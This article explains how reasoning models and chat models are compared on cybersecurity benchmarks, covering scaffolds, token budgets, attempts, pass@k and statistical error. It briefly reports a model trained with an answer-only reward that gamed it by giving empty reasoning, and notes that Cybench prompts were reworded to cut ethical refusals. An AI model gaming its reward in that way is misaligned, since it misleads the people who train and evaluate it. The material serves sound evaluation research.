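# Comparing reasoning models with standard language models on cybersecurity benchmarks

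## Chat models, reasoning models and how a cyber test is run

Cybersecurity benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that measure how well AI language models do security work, such as reading system logs for signs of an intrusion, finding flaws in software or breaking into a practice network. Developers and governments use the results to judge how much a model could help an attacker, and security teams use them to choose tools for defence. The early benchmarks suited models that answered questions straight away. Many current models write out long reasoning first, and evaluators let them work with programming and security tools for hours. A fair comparison of the two kinds must account for the evaluator's set-up as well as the differences between the models, because both affect the score.

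### Models and agents

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A chat model, the standard kind, begins its answer at once. A reasoning model has had extra training in writing out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then forced each clue to fit, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Reasoning takes more computing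 power, both in training and at each use, and the chain of thought can also stray from the problem or repeat itself without making progress.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes three stages of development. Early models guessed at answers. Researchers then found that the instruction to "think step by step" made a model write out its working, and developers later used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) to make models do this routinely. The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of reasoning models. Chat models and reasoning models therefore differ in training, but a chat model can still reason in writing when someone asks it to.

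An agent is a model that runs in a loop, in which it issues a command, receives the result and chooses what to do next. It acts through tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or a web browser. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop itself. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can differ from the model inside it in its inputs, its outputs, its interactions with the environment and its internal processing. The paper is about safety questionnaires and calls its evidence preliminary, but the same caution applies to security skills. A model that answers questions about intrusions well may not be good at carrying one out.

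Reasoning and agency are separate properties, and evaluators have tested every combination of the two. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) ran seven chat models and one reasoning model, o1-preview, as agents in the same loop. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gave the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions and no tools. Comparing a chat model's multiple-choice score with a reasoning model's score as an agent therefore changes two variables at once. Many scaffolds complicate the comparison further by making chat models reason. The standard agent in *Cybench* required every model to write a reflection, a plan and a thought before each command.

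### Why the two-way split has blurred

Many current models have an adjustable reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each answer or action. OpenAI's developer documentation lists values from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", and the supported values vary by model. GPT-5.6 supports the full range, so the same model can be tested once without reasoning and again with extensive reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol supports nothing below "low", so nobody outside OpenAI can test it with reasoning off.

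Using default settings does not avoid the problem, because the defaults differ between models. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning, the reasoning models before it default to medium effort, and GPT-5 Pro runs only at high. Deason and colleagues left every model's thinking level at its provider's default, which is a sensible way to test what a customer gets but does not isolate the effect of reasoning well.

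*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) labels GPT-4.1 inconsistently, listing it among the reasoning models in the text and among the ordinary proprietary models in the results table. The table is correct because GPT-4.1 answers directly. Averaging the reasoning group as the text defines it would therefore give a different number from averaging the group in the table.

Reasoning models are usually newer than the chat models that evaluators compare them with, so they have seen more recent material, and their developers have usually trained them to use tools as well. If such a model solves more tasks than an older chat model, the reason may be its chain of thought or its better handling of a command line. Running one model with reasoning on and off, as *DefenderBench* did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, removes most of these differences. This isn't quite the same as a comparison with a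 standard chat model, because a model with its reasoning switched off has still been trained to reason.

### Three families of security benchmark

Question-and-answer tests are the simplest. The model receives a question, often with a document attached, and can only answer it. In the malware part of *CyberSOCEval*, the document is a log of what a malicious program did when analysts ran it in a sealed environment. The log can nearly fill the 128,000 tokens that several of the models can hold at once. The 609 questions are multiple choice, with up to ten options, and more than one option can be right. The main score gives credit only for the exact set of right options, so a model that finds three out of four earns nothing, and blind guessing scores about 0.63%. Guessing scores far higher on other tests of this kind. *DefenderBench*, for example, shows the model a piece of code and asks whether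 it is vulnerable, yes or no, so a random answer scores about 50. The model can try again, up to five steps in all, only if its answer was in the wrong format.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained hacking exercise with a hidden secret string, the flag. The agent receives a short description, usually some files, and often the address of a practice server. It may run commands, write programs and query the server. It solves the task only by finding the flag, which is practically impossible to guess, and partial progress scores zero. *Cybench* has 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions, in categories that include cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. The first human team to solve each task took between two minutes, for the easiest, and nearly 25 hours, for the hardest.

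Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent that does nine-tenths of the work scores the same as one that never got started, so several benchmarks give partial credit. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) take checkpoints for each task from published solutions, then use an automated pipeline to summarise the agent's log and judge which checkpoints the agent reached. Unlike a string comparison, this judgement can be wrong. But a string comparison doesn't show how the agent got the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that an agent may exploit the intended flaw or take a shortcut, such as remembering the flag from training, and a plain score counts either as one solve.

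Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which an attack takes many steps that depend on one another. The agent receives a goal and a starting point, and must discover the rest of the network. It has a much wider choice of actions than in a CTF, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private benchmark described in a company working draft, includes monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Evaluators usually score how far the agent progressed through the attack as well as whether it reached the end.

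*DefenderBench* uses a much simpler version of this idea, turning a network simulator into a text game. The agent chooses among three types of action for up to 100 steps, and its score is the share of machines it controls. Low scores can mislead here too, because in one simulated network of 12 machines, models that generally took over nothing new still scored 8.33%, or one machine in 12.

Some tests share features of more than one family. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) includes BOTS v1, a defensive investigation in which an agent searches logs with Splunk, a commercial log-analysis tool, and earns points for what it finds. The agent gives answers, as in a quiz, but has to search for the evidence first. Tests of a model's own resistance to attack, such as whether instructions hidden in a file can hijack it, are a different subject.

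### One capture-the-flag attempt from prompt to stop

The worked example in *Cybench* comes from a Hong Kong competition and involves a login page that asks for one-time passwords. The attempt opens with a prompt that gives the agent its goal, the name of the practice server and a list of the files it can read. By this point the evaluator has already chosen the scaffold, which sets the format of the model's replies, and the reasoning effort, if the model has such a setting. The prompt's wording can also affect whether a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues met refusals on ethical grounds in their first trials, so they added a line telling the agent that it was a security expert taking part in a challenge, and afterwards only two of the eight models refused.

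The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file, and the scaffold runs it on an isolated Linux machine. The available commands depend on the tools the evaluator provides. *Cybench* gave its standard agent a plain command line and tried a fuller terminal and web search in further experiments.

When the output comes back, the scaffold controls how much of it the model sees and for how long. The agent in *Cybench* kept only the original prompt and its last three exchanges, so it lost anything it had learned earlier unless it had copied that into its running notes. Other scaffolds keep the whole history until it nears the model's memory limit, then replace the older parts with a summary, a technique called context compaction.

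The model now revises its approach and issues another command, and this part of the loop may repeat dozens of times. The reasoning effort setting applies at every turn but doesn't fix the total amount of reasoning. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of puzzle environments with no security content, compared an ordinary scaffold with one that had the agent stop and report its difficulties. The reporting version used more tokens (weighted by cost) in every comparison, and the paper suggests that writing the report may prompt extra reasoning even when the effort setting stays the same. It does not claim to show that the extra token use caused the reporting version's better scores.

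The agent eventually submits what it takes to be the flag, and the evaluator decides what happens if it is wrong. In *Cybench*, an answer ends the attempt, so the agent needs to be sure before submitting. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of automated red teaming (attack testing with permission), returns a message that the flag was incorrect and that the agent should keep trying, which lets the agent test its guesses.

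The attempt stops when the agent finds the flag, when it runs out of budget or, in some scaffolds, when it gives up. Evaluators count budgets in steps, tokens, tool calls or dollars. Token budgets, which limit how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, are now common. How often a model reaches that limit depends on its behaviour. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which national AI institutes ran two unnamed open models on the *Cybench* tasks and gave them a tool for giving up. One model hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. The other hit it in 19%, because it usually gave up long before.

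Finally, the evaluator chooses how many attempts the model gets at each task. On 45 of the 79 tasks in InterCode, an easier CTF set, one of the same two models succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so the result of a single attempt at any of those tasks would have depended partly on luck. With several attempts, an evaluator can report either the average success rate or the chance that at least one attempt succeeds (pass@k), which is never lower than the average.

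The original *Cybench* runs and the joint exercise used the same 40 tasks, and the conditions had little else in common:

| Evaluator's choice | Zhang and colleagues, main runs | Seah and colleagues, baseline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Command line | Command line and Python |
| Budget | 15 steps, with up to 6,000 tokens in and 2,000 out at each | 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |
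| Early exit | On submitting an answer | Also by a give-up tool |

The 2024 limits add up to 120,000 tokens at most, about a twentieth of the later budget. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a security model and tests it on *Cybench*, argues that a score on the benchmark without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. The 2024 limits also did not suit both kinds of model. When limited to 2,000 output tokens, o1-preview often returned an empty response, presumably because it used them all on reasoning before writing a command. Zhang and colleagues raised its limit to 32,768 and kept the seven chat models at 2,000.

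## Why one score cannot compare two kinds of model

*Cybench* raised o1-preview's output limit so that the limit would not hold it back, but the reasoning model and the seven chat models were then tested under different conditions. Keeping the limit at 2,000 tokens would have been no better, because the result would have depended on how well a reasoning model performs without room to reason. No setting was neutral, because a benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, and those conditions affect the two kinds of model differently.

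### What goes into a score

One can write the dependence as a function:

score = f(model, reasoning effort, scaffold, tools, budget, attempts, feedback, safeguards)

Feedback is whatever the evaluator tells the agent about its submissions, for example, that a flag was wrong. Safeguards count because a model that refuses a task scores zero, as if it had tried and failed. A gap between two scores is evidence about the models only if the other seven inputs match or someone has shown that the mismatch makes no difference.

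Correcting for a mismatch afterwards is hard because the effect of each input depends on the others. Ten million extra tokens do not help an agent whose scaffold stops it after 15 steps, but they may help the same agent a lot in a scaffold with context compaction. Adding a fixed number of points to a score therefore does not correct for a smaller token budget.

Published scores often leave out the information needed to check for a mismatch. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 sources reporting results on seven benchmarks, including developers' announcements, leaderboards and system cards (safety documents released with new models). They found no token budget in 69% of the sources, no number of attempts per task in 56%, and no limit on submissions per attempt in 46%.

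Most of those sources concern programming, mathematics, medicine or general knowledge, but two are blog posts from late 2024 about security tests by the UK AI Security Institute. One covers an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model, and the other o1, a reasoning model. Each model attempted 47 capture-the-flag tasks. McFadyen and colleagues list no token budget, step limit or number of attempts for either post, so a reader comparing the two scores can't tell from the posts whether the test conditions were the same.

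### A curve instead of a number

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at the same institute, report success as a curve over the tokens spent. For each attempt i, let sᵢ be the final score, which is either 1 or 0 on a capture-the-flag task. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. Then, for any number of tokens t:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

A successful attempt stays at zero until the tokens spent reach the point of success, and at one from then on. An attempt that never succeeds stays at zero throughout. The curve for a model is the mean over all N attempts:

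S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

Suppose an evaluator runs four attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens each. Three succeed, after 0.4 million, 3 million and 20 million tokens, and the fourth fails. The same four runs give a success rate of 25% at a token limit of 1 million, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 50 million.

Suppose a chat model solves 30% of tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens and 32% with 50 million, while a reasoning model solves 25% with 1 million and 60% with 50 million. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens will report that the chat model is 5 percentage points better, while one who stops at 50 million will report that the reasoning model is 28 points better. A leaderboard with one score per model doesn't show that the ranking depends on the token budget.

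In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured a reversal of this kind outside security. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to work over many turns. They then gave the original and the trained version eight attempts at each problem in a programming benchmark, with at most ten turns per attempt. With only a quarter of the turns, the original solved 42.8% of the problems and the trained version 31.5%. With all ten turns, the original solved 56.8% and the trained version 66.5%.

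Their tests on the smaller Qwen3-4B suggest that this happened because training mainly improved recovery from errors, which uses up turns. When both versions started from the same point in a programming task, the trained one chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it did so 67.3% of the time. These tests compared one model before and after training as an agent, so they don't show that the ranking of chat and reasoning models must reverse in the same way. Varying the turn limit during training also avoided the reversal. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the resulting 8B model beat the original at both ends of the range.

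Plotting a whole curve from one set of long runs assumes that the first million tokens of a long run look like a run capped at 1 million. An agent that knows its budget may behave differently under a tight cap, such as by trying a quick guess instead of a careful search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running fresh attempts at every limit, which takes more compute.

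### Attempts that the cap cut short

An attempt can fail because the agent was unable to solve the task, or because the evaluator stopped it too soon. Statisticians call the second kind of observation censored. For example, if a patient is still alive when a five-year medical trial ends, their survival time is more than five years, and recording it as exactly five would be wrong. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. If T is the number of interactions an agent would need and C is the number it is allowed, the evaluator observes only the smaller of the two. When the agent reaches C without success, T could be slightly larger than C, a hundred times larger, or infinite if the agent would never succeed.

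In the invented comparison, the chat model failed 70% of its tasks at 1 million tokens and the reasoning model failed 75%. By 50 million tokens, the chat model's failure rate fell by only 2 percentage points, while the reasoning model's fell by 35. That difference could not be predicted from the scores at 1 million tokens. Those scores are lower bounds on what each model can do with more tokens, and the scores with more tokens may be close to those bounds or far above them.

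Some tasks can't be completed under a tight cap. An agent that has to find a password on one machine before it can log in to another needs several commands in order, however good each command is. If the cap allows fewer commands than the shortest solution requires, every model scores zero and the scores can't show which model is better.

How a failed run ended gives some indication of whether a larger budget would have helped. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when its tokens ran out or when a separate model judged that the agent had submitted much the same answer three or more times in a row. When agents were told whether each answer was right, 39% of unsolved attempts on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, used the whole budget, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs. Most agents that failed on SWE-Bench Pro had got stuck, so extra tokens alone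 would probably have helped few of them, although a different scaffold might have. Neither benchmark tests security, but the two models in Seah and colleagues' joint exercise differed just as sharply on *Cybench*, which does. One usually ran out of tokens, while the other usually gave up.

Medical statisticians often handle censoring with Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the chance of an event at each moment from the cases still under observation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses them to compare models over episodes of up to 20 steps, where the event is a claim that ends the episode rather than a solved task. The method could also combine security runs that had different caps. But if an evaluator treated an agent that gave up as censored, the result would be misleading, because the calculation would assume that the agent would have gone on to succeed as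 often as the agents that kept working. McFadyen and colleagues' curve avoids this mistake by counting an abandoned attempt as zero at every larger budget.

### Ten attempts against one

An unequal number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. The standard way to estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The evaluator runs n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts c successes. Then:

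pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. If fewer than k attempts failed, every pick includes a success, so pass@k is 1. The evaluator calculates pass@k for each task and averages the results.

With one success in ten attempts, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Using the observed success rate of 10% to calculate 1 − 0.9⁵ gives about 41%, and Chen and colleagues found that this shortcut consistently gives low answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that, for their own formula, the attempts must be independent and n should be reasonably large compared with k. When n and k are both ten, the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the agent ever succeeded.

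Giving models different numbers of attempts can distort a comparison. In a hypothetical example, model A has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and model B has a 50% chance. With ten attempts, A's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a report gives A's result from ten attempts and B's from one, A scores about 15 points higher, even though B would succeed 99.9% of the time with ten attempts.

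Ten attempts also use about ten times as many tokens as one of the same length. McFadyen and colleagues therefore compare one attempt with several by fixing the total at B tokens, so each of k attempts gets B/k. Whether a large k is appropriate depends on the use. Someone working on a practice exercise can retry freely, since finding the flag confirms success, but an intruder whose first failure sets off an alarm may not get another chance.

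The calculation for model A assumes a 10% chance on every task. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 10%, but it will still score 10% after a thousand attempts. This is why Zhai and colleagues object to relying on the single-attempt rate. They note that a rise from 30% to 60% could mean a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now more reliably solves those it already solved occasionally.

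Even when two models get the same number of attempts, their ranking can depend on that number. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical case with three problems. One set of success chances is 0.1%, 70% and 90% (average 53%), and the other is 5%, 10% and 25% (average 13%). After ten attempts at each problem, both sets average about 67%. After twenty, the second set leads by 84% to 67%, because the first set's chance of success on its hardest problem is still very low.

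Something similar happens with real reasoning models, at least in mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to reason with the models they started from, which in some of the programming tests were ordinary chat models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. But *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on competition mathematics, the starting model overtook the trained one in a 7-billion-parameter pair but not in a 32-billion-parameter pair. Neither paper tested agents on security tasks.

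### How much forty tasks can show

Even a well-matched comparison may have too few tasks to show which of two models is better. If a model solves half of the 40 tasks in *Cybench*, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the same score would have an interval of about 38% to 62%. These intervals treat the tasks as a sample from a larger pool, which is right for a reader who cares about skill at such tasks in general. On either set, the chat model's 5-point lead in the invented comparison could easily be due to chance.

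Running each task ten times reduces the standard error less than the simple formula suggests, because results on the same task tend to be similar. With forty tasks, the formula treats the 400 results as independent and gives a standard error of 2.5 points. In the extreme case, where a model solves each task either always or never, the extra nine attempts add no information and the error is still 8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, which account for this similarity. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the ones evaluators usually report, and one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

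Comparing the models task by task is more sensitive than comparing two averages, because it ignores tasks that both solve or both fail. It can also show that a gap comes from only a few tasks. Zhai and colleagues trained a small model to use a search tool and tested it on 100 questions that each needed two searches, the second depending on the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained version solved 81 and the original 77. They present this as a sign that training can extend what an agent can do, in contrast to what Yue and colleagues found without tools. However, the two versions' results differed on only six questions, five solved only by the trained version and one only by the original. Six fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time.

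Cyber ranges make the problem worse. The Last Ones, one of the ranges that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, has 32 steps but is a single simulated network. More attempts would give a better estimate of a model's performance on that network, but little evidence of its performance on another.

### Identical conditions or the best set-up

The evaluator must choose what to hold equal, even with better statistics. They could legitimately ask which model does better under identical conditions, or what each model can do when someone sets it up as well as possible. A chat model could score higher than a reasoning model in one of these comparisons and lower in the other.

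Identical test conditions have the appeal of a controlled experiment. If two models share a scaffold, tools, budget and prompts, none of those alone can explain a difference in their scores. This approach is also practical because other evaluators can repeat the test and add new models later. McFadyen and colleagues argue for comparing generations of models this way, under the same protocol and at matched budgets across a wide range. Otherwise, apparent improvement in the models may partly reflect more generous test conditions.

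Identical test conditions can favor one kind of model, and overlooking this is a typical mistake in these comparisons. Yue and colleagues gave their starting models and trained models the same prompt, without worked examples. Evaluators commonly include examples for starting models because these models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers without them. Omitting the examples kept them from influencing the results, but some of the trained models' lead on a single attempt may have come from training in how to present an answer.

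It isn't obvious what "identical" limits are for a chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model writes more before each command, so it can use many more tokens if both get 50 steps, and will probably take fewer steps if both get 1 million tokens. An equal limit in dollars or hours would produce another comparison, because models differ in price and speed. An evaluator has to pick one unit, and the choice can favour one of the models.

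The case for testing each model in its best set-up is strongest when the question is how dangerous a model could be. An attacker can choose the scaffold, write new tools and pay for more tokens, and has no reason to keep to the conditions that suited a rival model. If a model can break into a network only with a particular scaffold, a government assessing the risk needs to know that it can. McFadyen and colleagues make a related distinction between the high-budget end of the success curve, which is informative about well-resourced actors, and the low-budget end, which is informative about people with less to spend. A company choosing a defensive tool may also prefer to test models in their best set-ups if it plans to adapt the tool to its own systems.

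A typical error in these comparisons is to credit a model with gains that came from the effort spent setting it up. Suppose a team spends three months improving the prompts and tools for its new reasoning model, then runs an old chat model with default settings and finds a 20-point gap. Nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the model and how much from the extra work. The team also can't know whether it found the best set-up for either model, because it stopped searching when time ran out. If it tried ten set-ups on the benchmark itself and reported the highest score, some of that score is luck.

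Tuning on separate tasks reduces the role of luck, and giving each model the same number of hours equalizes effort. Equal hours may still be unfair, because a week of work could greatly improve a chat model that needs a scaffold to make it plan, but might add very little to a reasoning model that already plans.

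## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

Running one model with its reasoning on and off gives the clearest evidence of what reasoning contributes. Comparing sibling models, which a developer trains from the same base in different ways, gives weaker evidence because the models have also learned from different examples. Comparing a reasoning model with a chat model from a different family gives the weakest evidence because the two may differ in almost every way.

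### One model with two settings

Zhang and colleagues' *DefenderBench*, from June 2025, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode on eight tests, using the same simple agent and prompts and averaging five runs of each. The model scored 81.65 overall without thinking, the best result in the study, and 78.40 with it.

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a chain-shaped network | 100.0 | 100.0 |
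| Taking over an irregular network | 100.0 | 76.67 |
| Spotting malicious messages | 96.20 | 94.40 |
| Spotting malicious web pages | 90.00 | 91.00 |
| Threat-intelligence quiz | 74.20 | 78.20 |
| Spotting vulnerable code, first set | 56.60 | 54.60 |
| Spotting vulnerable code, second set | 56.00 | 52.80 |
| Repairing vulnerable code | 80.18 | 79.50 |

The gap of 3.25 points comes almost entirely from the irregular network. If that test is excluded, the averages are 79.0 without thinking and 78.6 with it. The published scores are consistent with a network of six machines. If it had six, the thinking version compromised 23 of a possible 30 machines across its five runs. Two bad runs could produce that shortfall, and the results table gives no margins of error. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that thinking did harm, although it also found no overall benefit.

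With thinking switched off, the model already took over every machine in both networks, so thinking could add little. It may have saved some effort on the chain-shaped network, where the model averaged 43.4 steps with thinking and 50.2 without. On the threat-intelligence quiz, thinking raised the score by 4 points, but the gain could be chance, because with 500 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The repair test could hardly reward careful thought, because it measures how closely the model's code resembles the published fix. Copying the faulty code unchanged scores 83.24, higher than any model's score in the study.

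Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and several generations of models have followed it, so the result is weak evidence of how much current models gain from reasoning. An evaluator could repeat the experiment on GPT-5.6, which also lets users turn reasoning off, using networks hard enough to leave room for improvement.

### Siblings trained from one base

Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B, a small open model, on security text and then turned it into both a chat model and a reasoning model. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two on ten sets of security questions, with five trials of each. The reasoning model did better on eight of the ten sets.

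Its training had two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learned to imitate about two million worked examples, which the team had generated with the help of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and an automatic check rewarded those with correct answers. The team tested the model after each stage:

| Benchmark (scores in %) | Chat sibling | After supervised stage | After reinforcement learning |
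|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence quiz (CTIBench-MCQA) | 65.0 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| Matching vulnerabilities to types of weakness (CTIBench-RCM) | 70.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| The same task with newer vulnerabilities (CWE-Prediction) | 61.6 | 64.4 | 70.4 |
| Rating severity (CTIBench-VSP) | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Identifying attack techniques in reports (CTIBench-ATE) | 35.8 | 39.4 | 49.1 |
| Questions that need several steps of logic (CTI-Reasoning) | 36.4 | 44.0 | 41.1 |
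| General security knowledge (MMLU-Security) | 77.0 | 80.6 | 78.2 |
| General security knowledge (CyberMetric-2000) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| General security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| General security knowledge (SecEval) | 82.9 | 84.3 | 84.8 |

After the supervised stage, the model already wrote out its reasoning and beat the chat sibling by an average of 2.1 points. Reinforcement learning added another 1.7. The results vary a lot between tests. On CTIBench-RCM, the model scored slightly below the chat sibling after the supervised stage, so writing out its reasoning had not been enough to help, and its whole lead came from reinforcement learning. On CTI-Reasoning, the supervised stage added 7.6 points and reinforcement learning then lowered the score by 2.9, but that drop could easily be chance because the test has only 200 questions.

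Some of the gains in security scores from reinforcement learning could come from better instruction following rather than better reasoning. On HotpotQA, a non-security test whose questions require facts from several documents, the score rose from 9.6% to 54.8% during that training stage. Yang and colleagues attribute the earlier low score mainly to the model's failure to follow instructions.

The two models also differed in how much security training they received. Security made up more than a quarter of the reasoning model's two million training examples, including questions about the same catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques that the benchmarks cover. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chat model's developers kept security material to a minimum at the equivalent stage. A chat model trained on the same security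 material might have closed much of the gap.

Yang and colleagues had a training problem that also raises doubts about how much the written reasoning contributed. A simpler reward depended only on the final answer, so the model learned to give correct answers after empty or meaningless reasoning, sometimes just the word "No". The team then added a penalty for missing or trivial reasoning, but they don't give benchmark scores for the version without the penalty, so it is unclear how much accuracy the fuller reasoning added.

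Levi and colleagues at IBM ran a training experiment that separates the effect of practice from the effect of reasoning somewhat better. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on different versions of a large collection of security questions, with the same training budget for each copy. The copy trained on the original short answers averaged 68.6% over nine benchmarks. Another copy was trained on answers that a larger model had rewritten as step-by-step explanations, using formats that experts had helped design. It averaged 71.1%, or 72.7% when the larger model could also search the web.

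The 2.5-point gain without web searches is a rough estimate of the benefit of longer reasoning in the training data. It may be too high, because the larger model could have added its own security knowledge to the explanations. It also concerns the training examples, so it doesn't show how the finished model would perform with reasoning switched off.

### Unrelated models and unreliable labels

When a reasoning model is compared with an unrelated standard model, the result can depend on which two models are chosen. Yang and colleagues also tested several OpenAI models on their ten sets of questions. The chat model GPT-4.1 beat the reasoning model o3-mini on all ten, but GPT-5, another reasoning model, beat GPT-4.1 on eight. Neither comparison shows whether reasoning itself helps or hurts, because o3-mini is a small model built for low cost and GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1.

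Wrong labels make such comparisons even less reliable. *DefenderBench* labels the three GPT-4.1 models inconsistently. When they are correctly grouped as ordinary models, the ordinary commercial models lead the reasoning models by an average of 1.6 points on the printed overall scores. The lead grows to 7.0 points when they are counted as reasoning models. The study's conclusion that reasoning models did no better holds under either grouping, but the size of the gap means very little.

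Some of the printed overall scores are also wrong. The table lists o4-mini's overall score as 50.80, the lowest of OpenAI's four reasoning models, but its eight test scores average 59.4. Recalculating all four models' overall scores moves o4-mini to second among them.

*Advancing Software Vulnerability Detection with Reasoning LLMs* (2025), published the same month, reports a clear advantage for reasoning models. The researchers took C and C++ programs from the Software Assurance Reference Dataset, a public collection of labelled test cases, and asked five models how likely each program was to contain a vulnerability. DeepSeek-R1 classified 95.1% correctly and o3-mini 93.4%. The chat models GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku all scored lower. GPT-4o-mini's 95% confidence interval, 87.6% to 90.9%, was entirely below o3-mini's, so the gap between these two models is unlikely to be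 due to chance.

Model size might explain part of the gap, since GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are both lightweight models. DeepSeek-V3 is a better match for DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek trained both from the same base, and R1 still performed better. The researchers removed comments and file names that could give away the answer. They don't describe renaming functions, so labels such as "bad" could have remained in the function names.

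The advantage may not carry over to ordinary software. *DefenderBench* asked models a similar yes-or-no question about functions from two real projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. The best score was 59.6, by o3, compared with about 50 for guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.2 points lower with thinking than without. The metric is not the accuracy measure used for the labelled test cases, but scores this close to guessing suggest that real code is far harder for the models, with or without reasoning.

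### A missing gain on analysts' questions

Deason and colleagues, a team from Meta and CrowdStrike, published *CyberSOCEval* in September 2025 to measure the skills that analysts in a security operations centre use to watch for attacks and investigate them. Its malware questions are about logs from five kinds of malicious program, including ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and information stealers, which collect passwords.

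The threat-intelligence part has 588 questions about 45 published reports on attackers and their methods. The model receives each report as page images and may have to infer details the report doesn't state outright, such as which industry an attacker is targeting. Each question has up to six options, and several can be right. As in the malware part, the model gets credit only for selecting all the correct options and no others, so random guessing scores about 1.7%.

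Scores ranged from about 15% to 28% on malware and from 43% to 53% on threat intelligence. Giving the models the reports as text instead of page images raised their threat-intelligence scores by 5 to 10 points. The format therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of model, which made a difference of at most 10 points.

Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not show the large jump that researchers have seen in programming and mathematics. Deason and colleagues take this as a sign in their summary that developers haven't trained these models to reason about security analysis, but in their discussion they call the need for such training a hypothesis. They did not test it by training a model on security reasoning and checking whether its score rose.

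The finding is also somewhat uncertain because the team compared unrelated models at their default thinking levels. Newer and larger models tended to do better, which could either hide an effect of reasoning or imitate one. The team did not test the same models on programming or mathematics, so the contrast with those fields relies on other studies, which used different scoring methods. Still, the scores fell in a narrow range, so no reasoning model in the study could have beaten a chat model by more than about 13 points on malware or 10 on threat intelligence. Smaller advantages would be hard to detect because each score has a margin of error of about 3 or 4 points.

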